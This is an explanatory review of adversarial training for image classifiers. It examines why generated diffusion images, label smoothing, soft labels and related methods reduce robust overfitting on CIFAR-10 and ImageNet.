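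Direct evidence comes mainly from the runs without weight averaging in *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness*, where a million DDPM images kept robust accuracy stable after the learning rate cut. Those runs cut the rate once instead of shrinking it to zero, so the weights could keep changing and robust accuracy could have fallen. However, the paper plots this result but doesn't report the best and last accuracies, so a drop of a few tenths of a point could go unnoticed.

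*Robust Learning Meets Generative Models* (Sehwag, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2021) also reports good results with a training recipe that lists no weight averaging. Sehwag and colleagues trained a WRN-34-10 for 200 epochs with ten million DDPM images, which made up half of each batch. Its robust accuracy under AutoAttack was 60.6%, compared with 53.1% for an earlier TRADES network of the same size. A slightly smaller network reached a similar 60.73% with averaging and a million DDPM images. Generated images are evidently useful without averaging, but the paper includes no learning curves, so we can't tell whether robust accuracy declined during training.

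Later work has kept weight averaging, and Bartoldson and colleagues used τ = 0.995 again in 2024, including in the runs behind their scaling formulas. Testing the unaveraged weights would not require a separate training run, because the program already has both sets of weights in memory. Measuring PGD-40 accuracy for both throughout a single run with a million generated images would show how much they differ.

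## Do label smoothing and other remedies still help?

Label smoothing still helps slightly. With a million generated images, it adds about half a percentage point of robust accuracy, close to what it adds on CIFAR-10 alone. Most other remedies for robust overfitting that researchers have tested both with and without generated images help less with them, and some stop helping. Generated images already prevent almost all of the decline in robust accuracy during training, so any further gain has to come from raising its peak.

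### What label smoothing changes

An ordinary training label puts all the probability on one class. Label smoothing takes a share $s$ of that probability, called the strength, and spreads it evenly over all $K$ classes, including the labeled one:

$$q_{\text{labeled}} = 1 - s + \frac{s}{K}, \qquad q_{\text{other}} = \frac{s}{K}$$

CIFAR-10 has ten classes. Label smoothing at a strength of 0.1 gives a photograph of a frog a target of 0.91 (0.9 + 0.01) for frog and 0.01 for each of the other nine classes. At a strength of 0.4, the targets are 0.64 and 0.04.

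With an ordinary label, the network can always lower the cross-entropy loss by becoming more certain, so training keeps pushing its scores further apart. With a smoothed label, the loss is lowest when the predicted probabilities equal the targets, and more confidence than that raises it. At strength 0.1, the minimum is where the correct class scores ln(0.91/0.01) ≈ 4.5 above each of the others. This matters late in adversarial training, when the network already fits its training images almost perfectly and would otherwise keep growing more confident about them.

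Plain adversarial training applies the smoothed label directly to the perturbed image. TRADES uses the label only for the clean image, so smoothing affects the network's prediction on the perturbed image indirectly, by making its prediction on the clean image less extreme.

### Softer labels without generated data

Dong, Liu and Shang (2021), in *Label Noise in Adversarial Training*, argue that ordinary labels are wrong for perturbed images. A perturbation can make an image more ambiguous, but adversarial training keeps the original label at full certainty, and the mismatch acts like label noise. In their simplest example, the perturbation moves a share η of the true probability evenly onto the other classes, which is equivalent to mislabeling a share η of the images. Label smoothing at strength 0.1 would correct this exactly if η were 0.09. Real perturbations affect some images much more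 than others, so a single smoothing strength can be right only on average.

Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020) suggest more simply, in *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, that smoothing corrects the network's confidence. Their networks classified only 80% to 85% of clean images correctly, so near-certainty was unjustified. They tested smoothing strengths from 0 to 0.4, using plain adversarial training on CIFAR-10 for 110 epochs. The best strength raised accuracy under AutoAttack by 0.73 points on a ResNet-18 and 0.81 points on a WRN-34-10, and clean accuracy hardly changed. They report the checkpoint with the best PGD-10 accuracy, so these gains are in peak robustness and don't measure any reduction in the later decline. Other settings mattered far more. For example, raising the weight decay from 0.0001 to 0.0005 added 5.8 points on the WRN-34-10.

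Pang and colleagues also warn that label smoothing can cause gradient masking, in which a network's gradients no longer lead attacks to damaging perturbations and the network seems more robust than it is. This may have happened at high strengths in their tests, since accuracy on the WRN-34-10 kept rising up to a strength of 0.4 under PGD-10 but peaked at 0.2 under AutoAttack. However, smoothing also improved accuracy in seven of eight comparisons under RayS, an attack that uses only the predicted class and no gradients, so the gains at moderate strengths are probably real.

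A more elaborate approach is to learn the soft labels. In *Robust Overfitting may be mitigated by properly learned smoothening*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2021) combined weight averaging with knowledge distillation, in which a network learns from the predicted probabilities of a previously trained network, the teacher. Unlike uniform smoothing, a teacher can give "cat" more probability than "truck" when the picture shows a dog. Across five datasets and several kinds of adversarial training, the combination improved robust accuracy by 0.22 to 2.03 points and clean accuracy by 3.72 to 6.68. These results don't show how much the soft labels contributed on their own.

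Dong and colleagues tested the soft labels separately, using a procedure with two rounds of training:

1. Train a network with ordinary adversarial training and freeze it as the teacher.
2. Start training a second network of the same design. For each perturbed image, get the teacher's predicted probabilities.
3. Soften these by dividing the teacher's scores by a temperature $T$ before converting them to probabilities.
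4. Mix the result with the original label, giving the teacher's prediction a weight of λ, and use the mixture as the target.

For example, if λ is 0.8 and the softened prediction gives the labeled class 60%, the target for that class is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.68. They compared the fixed settings suggested by Chen and colleagues ($T$ = 2, λ = 0.5) with settings tuned to best predict the labels of perturbed validation images. On CIFAR-10, tuning gave $T$ = 1.47 and λ = 0.8. These values give the teacher more weight and soften its predictions less.

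The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack for a ResNet-18 variant, in percent, and best-to-last drops in points.

| Dataset | Best, ordinary labels | Best, tuned soft labels | Drop, ordinary labels | Drop, fixed soft labels | Drop, tuned soft labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | 47.35 | 49.05 | 5.93 | 2.43 | 0.25 |
| CIFAR-100 | 24.79 | 26.36 | 5.04 | 2.19 | 0.12 |
| TinyImageNet | 17.20 | 18.29 | 1.80 | 0.68 | −0.10 |

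Tuned soft labels almost eliminated the decline in robust accuracy without any new images, so generated data is not the only way to prevent it. But they improved the best checkpoint by less than two points on every dataset. Wang and colleagues improved theirs by 8.4 points with 500,000 generated images, though they used a larger network. Soft labels can replace early stopping, but they add far less robustness than generated images do.

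*Soften to Defend* (2024) also links robust overfitting to the memorization of noisy labels and proposes a similar remedy, in which the network refines its own labels during training without a separate teacher.

### Label smoothing with a million generated images

Wang and colleagues repeated the test of smoothing strengths with a million EDM images, training a WRN-28-10 for 400 epochs. The table compares their accuracies under AutoAttack with those of Pang and colleagues.

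| Strength | ResNet-18, no generated images (%) | WRN-34-10, no generated images (%) | WRN-28-10, 1 million generated images (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 48.51 | 52.19 | 62.83 |
| 0.1 | 48.76 | 52.74 | 63.35 |
| 0.2 | 49.20 | 53.00 | 63.27 |
| 0.3 | 49.24 | 52.70 | 63.12 |
| 0.4 | 48.83 | 52.71 | 62.87 |

With generated images, a smoothing strength of 0.1 added 0.52 points and 0.4 added almost nothing. The gain at 0.1 is about three times the standard deviation expected for the difference between two runs, so it is probably real. The difference between 0.1 and 0.2 is well within the noise. The gain at 0.1 is also about as large as the one on the WRN-34-10 at the same strength, so generated images do not seem to make smoothing redundant.

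Each run has only one reported accuracy, apparently from the checkpoint that early stopping selected. The 63.35% matches the best checkpoint of a run in the experiment that varied the number of images, and that run's last epoch scored 63.50%. The comparison therefore shows that smoothing slightly raises robust accuracy, but not whether it prevents a decline later in training.

Wang and colleagues used label smoothing at a strength of 0.1 throughout their other experiments, so it may have contributed to their flat learning curves, alongside weight averaging. Smoothing can't be the whole explanation, because robust accuracy still declined in their runs that used it without generated data. But training on a million generated images without smoothing might still have left a decline of a point or so, which smoothing then removed. They have already trained the network that would settle this, but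 haven't reported its robust accuracy at the last epoch.

### Could smoothing compensate for wrong labels?

Generated images can have wrong labels, and label smoothing might limit the damage. When Wang and colleagues used unconditional EDM, they labeled the images with a classifier that had 96.15% accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test set. If it was equally accurate on generated images, about 4% of the labels would be wrong, and fewer after the confidence filter. With a class-conditional generator, a label is wrong when the image doesn't show the requested class. Wang and colleagues don't report how often that happens.

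Label smoothing barely weakens the initial effect of a wrong label. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to a class's score is the predicted probability minus the target. Suppose the network correctly classifies an image as a frog and gives "cat" a probability of 0.01, but the label is "cat". The gradient on the cat score then has a magnitude of 0.99 with an ordinary label and 0.90 with a smoothed one. Smoothing makes more difference if the network trains on the image often enough to memorize its label. The smoothed label stops raising the cat score once the probability of "cat" reaches 0.91, whereas an ordinary label keeps raising it toward 1. In a 400-epoch run with a million images, each generated image is used about 14 times, so some memorization is possible.

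A smoothing strength of 0.1 is also higher than a 4% label error rate would justify. If the errors were spread evenly across the other nine classes, the matching strength would be about 0.04. On CIFAR-100, where the corresponding classifier had 80.47% accuracy, it would be about 0.2. Real errors are uneven, since a classifier confuses cats with dogs much more often than with trucks, so uniform smoothing would be a crude correction even at the right strength.

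With generated images, label smoothing at 0.1 raised clean accuracy by 0.72 points, whereas Pang and colleagues found changes of less than 0.2 points in either direction. This is one weak sign that label errors matter, but the use of TRADES, which applies the label to the clean image, could also explain the difference.

Wang and colleagues compared smoothing strengths on only one set of labels, so they did not test whether smoothing compensates for wrong labels. A direct test could reuse the good and poor labels from the experiment by Gowal and colleagues. If smoothing does compensate, it should help more, and the best smoothing strength should be higher, with the poor labels than with the good ones.

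### Augmentation and weight perturbation

Data augmentation loses its benefit most clearly. Rebuffi and colleagues found that on CIFAR-10 alone, CutMix with weight averaging beat random shifts by about three points. But when Wang and colleagues trained with a million EDM images, CutMix reduced accuracy under AutoAttack from 63.35% to 62.81%. None of the four other methods they tried beat simple shifts and flips. IDBH, which was designed for adversarial training and does best among these methods without extra data, reached 63.24%. Augmentation likely stopped helping because a million new images already provide the variety it is meant to create. The result may not be general, though. Gowal and colleagues reported that CutMix does work with generated images, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the outcome depends on the implementation.

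Adversarial weight perturbation, from the 2020 paper *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization*, perturbs the network's weights as well as the training images. The method favors flat minima by shifting the weights slightly before each update, in a direction that raises the loss on the perturbed images. It computes the update at the shifted weights, then undoes the shift.

Wang and colleagues list a WRN-34-10 that was trained with weight perturbation and without generated data. It reached 56.17% under AutoAttack, 1.8 points more than the larger WRN-34-20 of Pang and colleagues. Neither Wang and colleagues nor Huang and colleagues report results for weight perturbation combined with generated images, so their papers don't show how much of its benefit would remain. Weight averaging may already provide part of that benefit, since it also seems to lead to flatter minima.

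### ADR and IKL

Two more recent methods change the training targets or the loss. In *Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification Improves Adversarial Training*, Wu, Wang and Chen (2024) found that robust networks tend to produce smoother and better-calibrated predictions, and so they blame robust overfitting on overconfident labels. Their method, ADR, replaces the ordinary labels with soft labels from the network being trained, so it needs no separate teacher. Cui and colleagues (2024) introduced IKL, which modifies the Kullback–Leibler loss that TRADES uses.

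On CIFAR-10, Huang and colleagues compare both with their own added loss, diffusion representation alignment (DRA). The last two columns give accuracy under AutoAttack, first with the usual ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 and then with an ℓ2 limit of 0.5, a kind of perturbation the networks did not train on. All accuracies are in percent.

| Generated images | Network | Method | Clean | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
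| None | WRN-34-10 | Baseline | 84.62 | 55.27 | 62.28 |
| None | WRN-34-10 | ADR | 86.11 | 55.26 | 61.83 |
| None | WRN-34-10 | IKL | 85.31 | 57.15 | 61.86 |
| None | WRN-34-10 | DRA | 89.18 | 57.71 | 66.10 |
| 1 million | WRN-28-10 | Baseline | 91.12 | 63.35 | 66.70 |
| 1 million | WRN-28-10 | DRA | 92.32 | 64.09 | 69.19 |
| 20 million | WRN-28-10 | Baseline | 92.44 | 67.31 | 70.25 |
| 20 million | WRN-28-10 | IKL | 92.16 | 67.75 | 69.61 |
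| 20 million | WRN-28-10 | DRA | 93.17 | 67.86 | 71.77 |

IKL improved ℓ∞ robustness by 1.88 points without generated data and by 0.44 points with 20 million generated images. The gain shrank partly because a more robust baseline makes fewer errors under attack, but IKL also removed a smaller share of those errors, about 4.2% in the first case and 1.3% in the second. It raised clean accuracy by 0.69 points without generated data and lowered it by 0.28 points with it.

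The 0.44 points cannot come from preventing robust overfitting, because the baseline run with 20 million images had no measurable decline to prevent.

Without generated data, ADR raised clean accuracy by 1.49 points and left ℓ∞ robustness unchanged. This is probably weak evidence about whether ADR prevents a decline, because the table gives one accuracy per network and omits the drop from the best checkpoint to the last. Huang and colleagues also took the baseline figures from earlier papers or measured them on released networks, so the ADR network and the baseline may differ in ways other than ADR. They give no ADR result with generated images, but cite earlier work reporting that both ADR and IKL trade clean accuracy for robustness in that setting.

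These remedies might be more useful with fewer generated images. With 100,000, Wang and colleagues' network still lost 5.4 points after its peak, about as much as Dong and colleagues' ResNet-18 lost without any. Tuned soft labels cut the ResNet-18's drop to 0.25 points. Training with 100,000 images and tuned soft labels would show whether better labels can partly replace several hundred thousand more images.

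### Learning from the diffusion model's features

DRA uses the diffusion model as a teacher as well as a source of images. A diffusion model has to recognize what is in a noisy picture in order to clean it up, and Huang and colleagues found that its internal features, the activations inside the network, are varied and somewhat resistant to small perturbations. The term that DRA adds to the training loss rewards the classifier for producing similar features:

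$$L_{\text{total}} = L_{\text{TRADES}} - \lambda \cos\big(g(h(x')),\, d(x)\big)$$

$h(x')$ denotes the classifier's features for the perturbed image, and $d(x)$ denotes the frozen diffusion model's features for the original image with a little noise added. A small network $g$ translates between the two, and the cosine measures how closely their directions match. Huang and colleagues set λ, the weight of the new term, to 1.2. On CIFAR-10 they used the same EDM that had generated the images, and training took about 4% longer. The trained classifier runs without the diffusion model, so inference is no slower.

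The gain in ℓ∞ robustness was 2.44 points without generated data, 0.74 with a million images and 0.55 with 20 million. With a million images, the DRA network reached 64.09% after 400 epochs, about the same as the 63.96% that Wang and colleagues got after 800. With 20 million, DRA and IKL had nearly the same ℓ∞ robustness, but the DRA network's clean accuracy was one point higher and its ℓ2 robustness was over two points higher.

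The CIFAR-10 comparison changes the network as well as the data, since the runs without generated images used a WRN-34-10 and the others a WRN-28-10. The ImageNet comparison is cleaner because it used the same pretrained networks in both settings and averaged three runs. For a ConvNeXt-B, DRA added 2.37 points without generated images and 2.08 with four million, a difference small enough to be noise. For a ViT-B/16, the gain fell from 1.33 points to 0.65. DRA kept most of its benefit alongside generated images on the ConvNeXt-B, but only about half on the ViT-B/16.

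The diffusion model's features seem to matter more than simply having an extra target. With a million generated images, robust accuracy was 64.09% using those features and 63.35% for the baseline without DRA. It fell to 62.62% when Huang and colleagues replaced them with features from a network of the same design trained to classify noisy images. Features from Stable Diffusion 1.5, a general-purpose image generator trained on outside data, gave 63.60%, which was also lower than the result with the diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10 itself.

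## Why do generated images reduce robust overfitting?

The most likely reason is that generated images make it harder for the network to memorize individual training images. The evidence is indirect, because the experiments that best link memorization to the decline in robust accuracy used only original images. Experiments with generated images have mostly tested a different explanation, that 50,000 photographs are too few to learn robust classification from.

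| Proposed cause of the decline | What should happen with generated images | Evidence so far |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Too few training images | They help if they look realistic and add variety | Tests with generated images, mostly of the level of robustness |
| Memorization of hard images | They help if they leave less opportunity to memorize | Tests with original images only |
| Loss of features that several classes share | The network keeps those features until the end of training | Tests with original images only |
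| Reliance on features that an attack can exploit | The network relies on such features less | Measurements on finished networks trained with generated images |

### Are there too few training images?

Schmidt and colleagues proved in 2018 that robust classification can need far more examples than ordinary classification, even in a very simple setting. Each input $x$ has $d$ coordinates and a label $y$ of +1 or −1:

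$$x = y\,\theta^* + \sigma z$$

Here $\theta^*$ is a fixed vector of length $\sqrt{d}$, so its coordinates have a typical size of 1, and $z$ is standard Gaussian noise. The noise level $\sigma$ can be as high as a small constant times $d^{1/4}$. According to the lecture notes *Kernels, Data & Physics* (2023), one example is enough to learn a classifier that is accurate on clean inputs, but a robust classifier needs at least a constant times $\sqrt{d}$ examples.

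A rough calculation shows where the $\sqrt{d}$ comes from. The natural classifier averages its $n$ training examples and predicts the sign of $w \cdot x$:

$$w = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i x_i$$

This $w$ equals $\theta^*$ plus an error of about $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$ in each coordinate. On a clean input, the errors point in random directions and mostly cancel, so even $n = 1$ works. An attacker who can change every coordinate by $\epsilon$ can make every change lower the score. The total drop is $\epsilon$ times the sum of the absolute values of $w$'s coordinates, or roughly $\epsilon d \sigma/\sqrt{n}$ when the errors are large. The score of a typical clean input is about $d$, so the classifier withstands the attack only if $n$ exceeds about $\epsilon^2\sigma^2$, which is proportional to $\sqrt{d}$ at the highest noise level.

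Schmidt and colleagues proved that the gap exists for every training algorithm and every type of model, but it isn't an estimate for real photographs. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 coordinates, and the square root of 3,072 is only about 55.

The result explains why robust networks do much worse on test images than on training images, but not why they get worse on test images as training continues. The averaging classifier isn't trained iteratively, so its accuracy can't peak and then fall. Explaining the decline requires the further assumption that a network trained on too few examples eventually starts fitting their peculiarities.

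Some of the best support for the sample-size explanation comes from certified training, which produces networks whose predictions provably stay the same under any perturbation within the limit. *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models* (2023) reports gains of up to 5.28 points from generated images on CIFAR-10. The gains were largest for the networks with the largest gap between training and test accuracy, as expected if those networks had too little data. The generated images removed most of the gap, and one million images reduced it as much as ten million.

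### How can a generator add anything new?

The generator learns from the same 50,000 photographs as the classifier. In the Gaussian setting above, such a generator would not help, because it would center its output on the average of the $n$ examples it was fitted to. A million generated examples would then give almost exactly the same $w$ as the original $n$.

Fitting a generator, sampling from it and training a classifier on the samples is one long training algorithm applied to the original photographs, so any limit that holds for every algorithm also holds for this one. Yet generated images raised the best robust accuracy of Wang and colleagues' WRN-28-10 by up to ten points under AutoAttack. The photographs must therefore have contained useful information that ordinary adversarial training did not extract.

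The generator contributes assumptions about what images look like. Many distributions are consistent with 50,000 photographs, and a diffusion model's architecture and denoising task bias it toward some of them. If those assumptions are good, its samples include plausible images that are missing from the training set. The assumptions matter, because BigGAN and DDPM learned from the same photographs, yet classifiers trained on their samples turned out very different.

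The nearest-neighbor tests also suggest that DDPM doesn't simply copy its training images, because its images were about as likely to be closest to a test image as to a training image. Gowal and colleagues measured how much of the test set each generator covered. About 49% of the test images were the nearest test image to at least one DDPM image, compared with 39% for BigGAN and 12% for the blurry images from a Gaussian fit.

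The labels add information too. An ordinary classifier trained on the same photographs has over 95% clean accuracy, much higher than a robust classifier's. Training the robust network on the ordinary classifier's labels for generated images transfers some of what that classifier learned.

In *Why Do Artificially Generated Data Help Adversarial Robustness?* (2022), Xing, Song and Cheng analyzed this two-stage procedure statistically. They found that a high-quality generator helps greatly when the attack is strong, and that even a poor one helps somewhat. Robust overfitting is also worse under stronger attacks, so generated images should help most where overfitting is worst. Xing extended the theory to two-layer neural networks in *Adversarial Training in High-Dimensional Regression* (2025).

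### How good do the images have to be?

Gowal and colleagues worked out when training on generated images could match training on the true distribution. They list four conditions:

1. The ordinary classifier labels every realistic image correctly.
2. The generator's distribution is the same as the real one.
3. The generator never produces a slightly perturbed version of a realistic image that fools the ordinary classifier.
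4. The generator has some chance of producing every kind of realistic image.

Conditions 1 and 2 are sufficient for a network of limited capacity. If capacity and compute are unlimited, conditions 3 and 4 can replace condition 2. A generator that rarely produces realistic images is then good enough, because the network can fit the useless images as well as the few useful ones.

Gowal and colleagues use this to explain why blurry images sampled from a fitted Gaussian raised robust accuracy by 0.93 points, a gain comparable to those from weight averaging or TRADES. A Gaussian gives every region of image space some probability, so it satisfies condition 4. The blurry images helped when original images made up 50% to 90% of each batch. With a smaller share of original images, robust accuracy dropped, as expected for a network of limited capacity.

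The argument is weak for a set of a million images, because a Gaussian is so unlikely to produce a realistic photograph that a million samples would almost certainly include none. The blurry images may instead work as a regularizer, by making the network classify broad patterns of color and shape that it can't get right by memorizing photographs. The 0.93-point difference comes from one accuracy per setting, so it doesn't show whether the blurry images also reduced the decline during training.

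To test the conditions, Gowal and colleagues treated BigGAN's output as the real data and measured robust accuracy on 10,000 new BigGAN images. In one experiment, 99% of the training images came from the Gaussian fit, and the other 1% were BigGAN images from zero to ten of the classes. Larger networks benefited more from each added class. With all ten classes, the WRN-70-16's robust accuracy was 17.37 percentage points higher than the ResNet-18's. A larger network can therefore partly make up for a poor generator, provided the generator's output covers the real data.

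The four conditions apply to the best possible network trained on unlimited generated images. They don't involve the number of images or the length of training, so they can't be used to predict when robust accuracy will start to fall.

### Memorizing hard images

Some photographs may be so hard to classify under attack that a network can fit them only by memorizing them. Two papers from 2026 attribute robust overfitting to such photographs.

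In *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, Lee and Chung trained 60 ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, using six training methods with ten random seeds each. They called a training image "unlearnable" if all 60 networks, each tested at its most robust epoch, misclassified it under PGD-10. There were 5,217 such images, about a tenth of the training set. The count fell to 1,697 for the larger WRN-28-10. It fell to 38 for a ResNet-18 when the perturbation limit was 2/255, where the decline in robust accuracy is mild.

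They then shuffled the labels of the unlearnable images and trained a ResNet-18 on the full training set. By the end of training, the model predicted the shuffled labels for almost all of these images, even under attack. Its robust accuracy on test images rose and fell just as it did with the correct labels. Shuffling the labels of an equal number of learnable images instead made test accuracy much worse.

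The shuffling test shows that the correct labels of unlearnable images contribute almost nothing to robustness. It doesn't prove that memorizing these images causes the decline, because the curve would also stay the same if the images had no effect. Lee and Chung found stronger evidence in a second experiment. They replaced up to 20% of a set of learnable images with unlearnable ones, and the decline got worse as the unlearnable share increased.

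Changing the targets also had a large effect. ResNet-18 students were trained to match the predictions of robust teachers, using five distillation methods. After peaking, the students' robust accuracy fell by an average of 7.23 points when the teacher was very confident about the unlearnable images, but by only 0.53 points when the teacher was uncertain. The two teachers also differed in other ways, but the result is consistent with the idea that pressure to fit these images causes this drop.

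Lee and Chung also proved a theorem about a two-layer network that can't represent the feature needed to classify unlearnable examples. If the training data contains no such examples, the network learns the useful feature and its robust test error approaches zero. If the data contains even a few, the network memorizes random noise in at least one of them, and its robust test error stays at about one-half or more. The theorem simplifies adversarial training by having the training attack perturb only the useful part of each input, so the network is never trained to resist attacks that exploit the memorized noise.

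Real networks show similar damage. In plain adversarial training, 10.21% of test images were classified correctly under PGD-20 at the best checkpoint but not at the last, while 3.30% went from incorrect to correct. The last checkpoint still classified over 95% of the images in the first group correctly when they were clean, so its predictions on them had mainly become easier to change with an attack.

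Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, reached much the same conclusion using a different definition of difficulty. They ranked CIFAR-10 images by how often the network misclassified them during training. Test robustness started to fall just as the network began to fit the 10,000 hardest images, right after the learning rate cut.

Several of their experiments suggest that the network memorizes the hardest images:

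- A network trained on all 50,000 images reached up to 100% robust accuracy on the 5,000 hardest. When they left those images out of training, its robust accuracy on them was 0%.
- Adversarial training on only the 10,000 hardest images gave 8.68% robust accuracy on the test set, below the 10% expected from guessing. The 10,000 easiest gave 39.56%.
- Shuffling the labels of the 5,000 hardest images hardly affected robust accuracy on the test set, in agreement with Lee and Chung.

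Ordinary training can learn from the same hard images. A network trained on the 10,000 hardest images without attacks had 77.60% clean accuracy, close to the 78.46% for one trained on the 10,000 easiest. The hard images therefore contain useful information, but much of it seems to be in features that an attacker can easily change.

Removing the 10,000 hardest images raised robust accuracy from 51.80% to 53.36% but lowered clean accuracy from 87.19% to 84.70%. Robust accuracy began to fall again when more than about 20% of the training set was removed. To avoid choosing a cutoff, Lee and colleagues keep every image and apply more label smoothing to the harder ones.

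### Is the problem hard images or small losses?

Yu, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training and Beyond*, seem to contradict this account because they attribute robust overfitting to images with a small loss. They trained a ResNet-18 variant on CIFAR-10 and removed images according to their current loss under attack. Robust accuracy still fell when they removed images with large losses shortly before the decline would normally begin, but not when they removed images with small losses from the start of training.

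Yu and colleagues suggest that the attack becomes too weak for some images as the network gets more robust, and that training on these easy images then does harm. They keep these images but raise the loss on them, either by rescaling it or by perturbing the network's weights. This eliminated robust overfitting without extra data.

Changes in loss during training explain part of the contradiction. Most of the harm came from images whose losses fell from larger values to small ones after the learning rate cut. A hard image that the network has just memorized would show the same change. Removing small-loss images may therefore work because it stops training on an image once the network has started to memorize it.

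The experiment on images with large losses is harder to reconcile with the memorization account. If hard images cause the decline, removing them around epoch 100 should have prevented or at least reduced it. Removal may have failed because Yu and colleagues selected images by their loss at one moment, while Lee and colleagues counted errors over many epochs, so the two groups probably removed different images. The network may also have gone on to memorize moderately difficult images once the hardest were gone.

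In both accounts, the damage comes from fitting particular images too closely, so generated images should help if they prevent this. Wang and colleagues found that generated images do lower robust accuracy on the training images, as both accounts would predict. But the link to generated data is an inference, because Yu and colleagues, Lee and Chung, and Lee and colleagues did not add generated images in the experiments described here.

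### Are generated images easier or harder than real ones?

If hard images cause robust overfitting, the difficulty of the generated images matters. Wang and colleagues think that some of EDM's images are hard to classify robustly, and that these help the network. *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness* (Hu, Leino and colleagues, 2023) concludes that generated images help because they are "easier to classify on average".

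Hu and colleagues used a form of certified training that strictly limits how quickly the network's output can change with its input. This limit makes even the training data hard to fit. They argue that the network wastes much of its capacity on memorizing outliers and images close to the boundary between classes. Adding easier images makes those hard cases a smaller share of the data, so the network can use more of its capacity to learn a robust boundary.

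In one set of CIFAR-10 experiments, provable robust accuracy under an ℓ2 perturbation limit of 36/255 rose from 69.2% with only original images to 76.5% with equal numbers of original and generated images in each batch, and to 78.1% with three generated images for every original. These networks tend to underfit, so most of the 8.9-point gain probably didn't come from preventing overfitting. Generated images must have some other benefit, which may also explain part of the higher peak robust accuracy in adversarial training.

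Both groups inferred the difficulty of the images from training accuracy instead of measuring it directly. Hu and colleagues found that training accuracy rises faster on generated images, but they had also discarded the 20% of generated images that an ordinary classifier was least sure about, which makes the remaining set easier. Wang and colleagues used final training accuracy, which can also fall because the network sees each image fewer times.

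The two claims are compatible, since a set of images can be easier on average and still include many hard ones. Gowal and colleagues' experiment with generated images alone suggests that DDPM images are such a set. New DDPM images were easier for their network than real test images, but the network still misclassified more than a third of the DDPM images under attack.

That network had trained on DDPM images, which gave it an advantage on new ones. A fairer comparison would use a network trained only on original photographs and stopped at its peak robust accuracy, then measure its robust accuracy on test images and on new generated images. Suitable networks are already public, so this would need no new adversarial training.

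### Do generated images dilute the hard ones?

Hu and colleagues make an argument about dilution that could also apply to robust overfitting. About 3.4% of CIFAR-10 images are unlearnable for a WRN-28-10. At an original-to-generated ratio of 0.3, those images make up only 1% of the training images, and in a 400-epoch run the network trains on each of them 120 times instead of 400.

But dilution of the hard photographs can't be the whole explanation. Wang and colleagues used the same ratio of 0.3 with every amount of generated data, so the hard photographs were equally diluted in all those runs. Yet the drop under AutoAttack was 6.86 points with 50,000 generated images and practically zero with 500,000.

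Across the runs, the number of times the network saw each generated image fell from 280 to 28. If some generated images are hard, the network can memorize them in a small set, just as it memorizes hard photographs, but in a large set it sees each one too rarely to do so. This would explain why the number of distinct images matters even when the mix in each batch stays the same. It also fits the lack of a measurable drop with five million unfiltered images, which presumably included many hard ones.

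It is harder to explain why the hard photographs cause less overfitting when generated images are added. Without generated images, robust accuracy peaked after 91 passes over each photograph. The runs with generated images made 120 passes, so the network had time to memorize the hard photographs in those runs too, unless the generated images interfered. They might interfere because weights that fit the noise in one photograph would cause errors on many generated images, which training would then have to correct.

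One clue comes from Lee and Chung, who computed the entropy of published networks' predictions on perturbed versions of the unlearnable images. Entropy is 0 when a network assigns all probability to one class and about 2.3 when it assigns equal probability to all ten. All three networks below were trained with generated images.

| Network | Entropy on unlearnable images |
| --- | --- |
| WRN-28-10, Gowal and colleagues | 0.198 |
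| WRN-94-16, Bartoldson and colleagues | 0.872 |
| WRN-70-16, Rebuffi and colleagues | 1.582 |

Even after training with 100 million DDPM images, the WRN-28-10 was almost certain about photographs that every ResNet-18 had misclassified under attack. So generated images don't always keep a network from fitting the hard photographs. The WRN-28-10 may have learned some of them properly, since larger networks have fewer unlearnable images. The high entropy of Rebuffi and colleagues' network may come partly from CutMix, which trains the network on mixed labels. Lee and Chung computed the perturbations against a different network, so these figures don't measure how the three networks would perform under a direct attack.

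Repeating the label-shuffling test with a million generated images would be more informative. If the network still fits the shuffled photographs but its test robustness no longer falls, the generated images make memorization harmless. If the network doesn't fit the shuffled photographs, the generated images prevent memorization.

### Do the network's features change?

Wei and colleagues explain robust overfitting by the features that the network uses. Some features are specific to one class, while others are useful for several, such as wheels for automobiles and trucks. They measured how much the classes share features as follows:

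1. For each perturbed test image, multiply every feature's activation by its weight in the score of the correct class.
2. Average the results over all the images in a class, which gives one vector per class.
3. Compute the cosine similarity between the vectors for every pair of classes.
4. Add up the positive similarities.

The network's total use of features shared between classes increased until its most robust epoch, then fell as it overfitted. Wei and colleagues argue that ordinary labels eventually discourage the use of shared features. For example, a wheel helps the network rule out frogs and horses, but it also raises an automobile's truck score. Once the training loss is low, the easiest way to reduce it further is to rely less on wheels, even though they help with new images. When Wei and colleagues trained with soft labels from a teacher, the best and last checkpoints used shared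 features to about the same extent.

Generated images usually have ordinary labels, so they don't remove this pressure directly. But they could delay or prevent the change by keeping the training loss high enough that shared features remain worth using. If so, a network trained with a million generated images should share features about as much at the end of training as at its peak. The measurements described here don't test this, because they come from networks trained on original images. They also don't show whether losing shared features causes the decline or is just another result of memorization.

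Huang and colleagues studied networks trained with generated images. They used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a network's features vary most, and kept only the top few directions before the final classification layer. They counted how many directions the network needed to retain 99% of its clean accuracy, and how many gave the highest robust accuracy.

| Training of the WRN-28-10 | Directions needed for clean accuracy | Directions that maximize robust accuracy |
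| --- | --- | --- |
| Original images | 14 | 9 |
| Original images with DRA | 42 | 22 |
| Generated images added | 11 | 11 |
| Generated images added, with DRA | 15 | 23 |

Huang and colleagues, citing Hu and colleagues, suggest that generated images may lower the first number because they are easier to classify. The second number rose from 9 to 11. Without generated images, the network needed directions beyond the ninth to classify clean images well, but keeping them made it more vulnerable to attack. With generated images, this conflict disappeared. One possible explanation is that the extra directions had contained details memorized from individual photographs, but Huang and colleagues didn't test this.

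Generated images also made the features of an ImageNet network easier to break down into a few separate components. Some researchers think adversarial attacks exploit features that overlap inside a network, so features that are easier to separate might be harder to attack.

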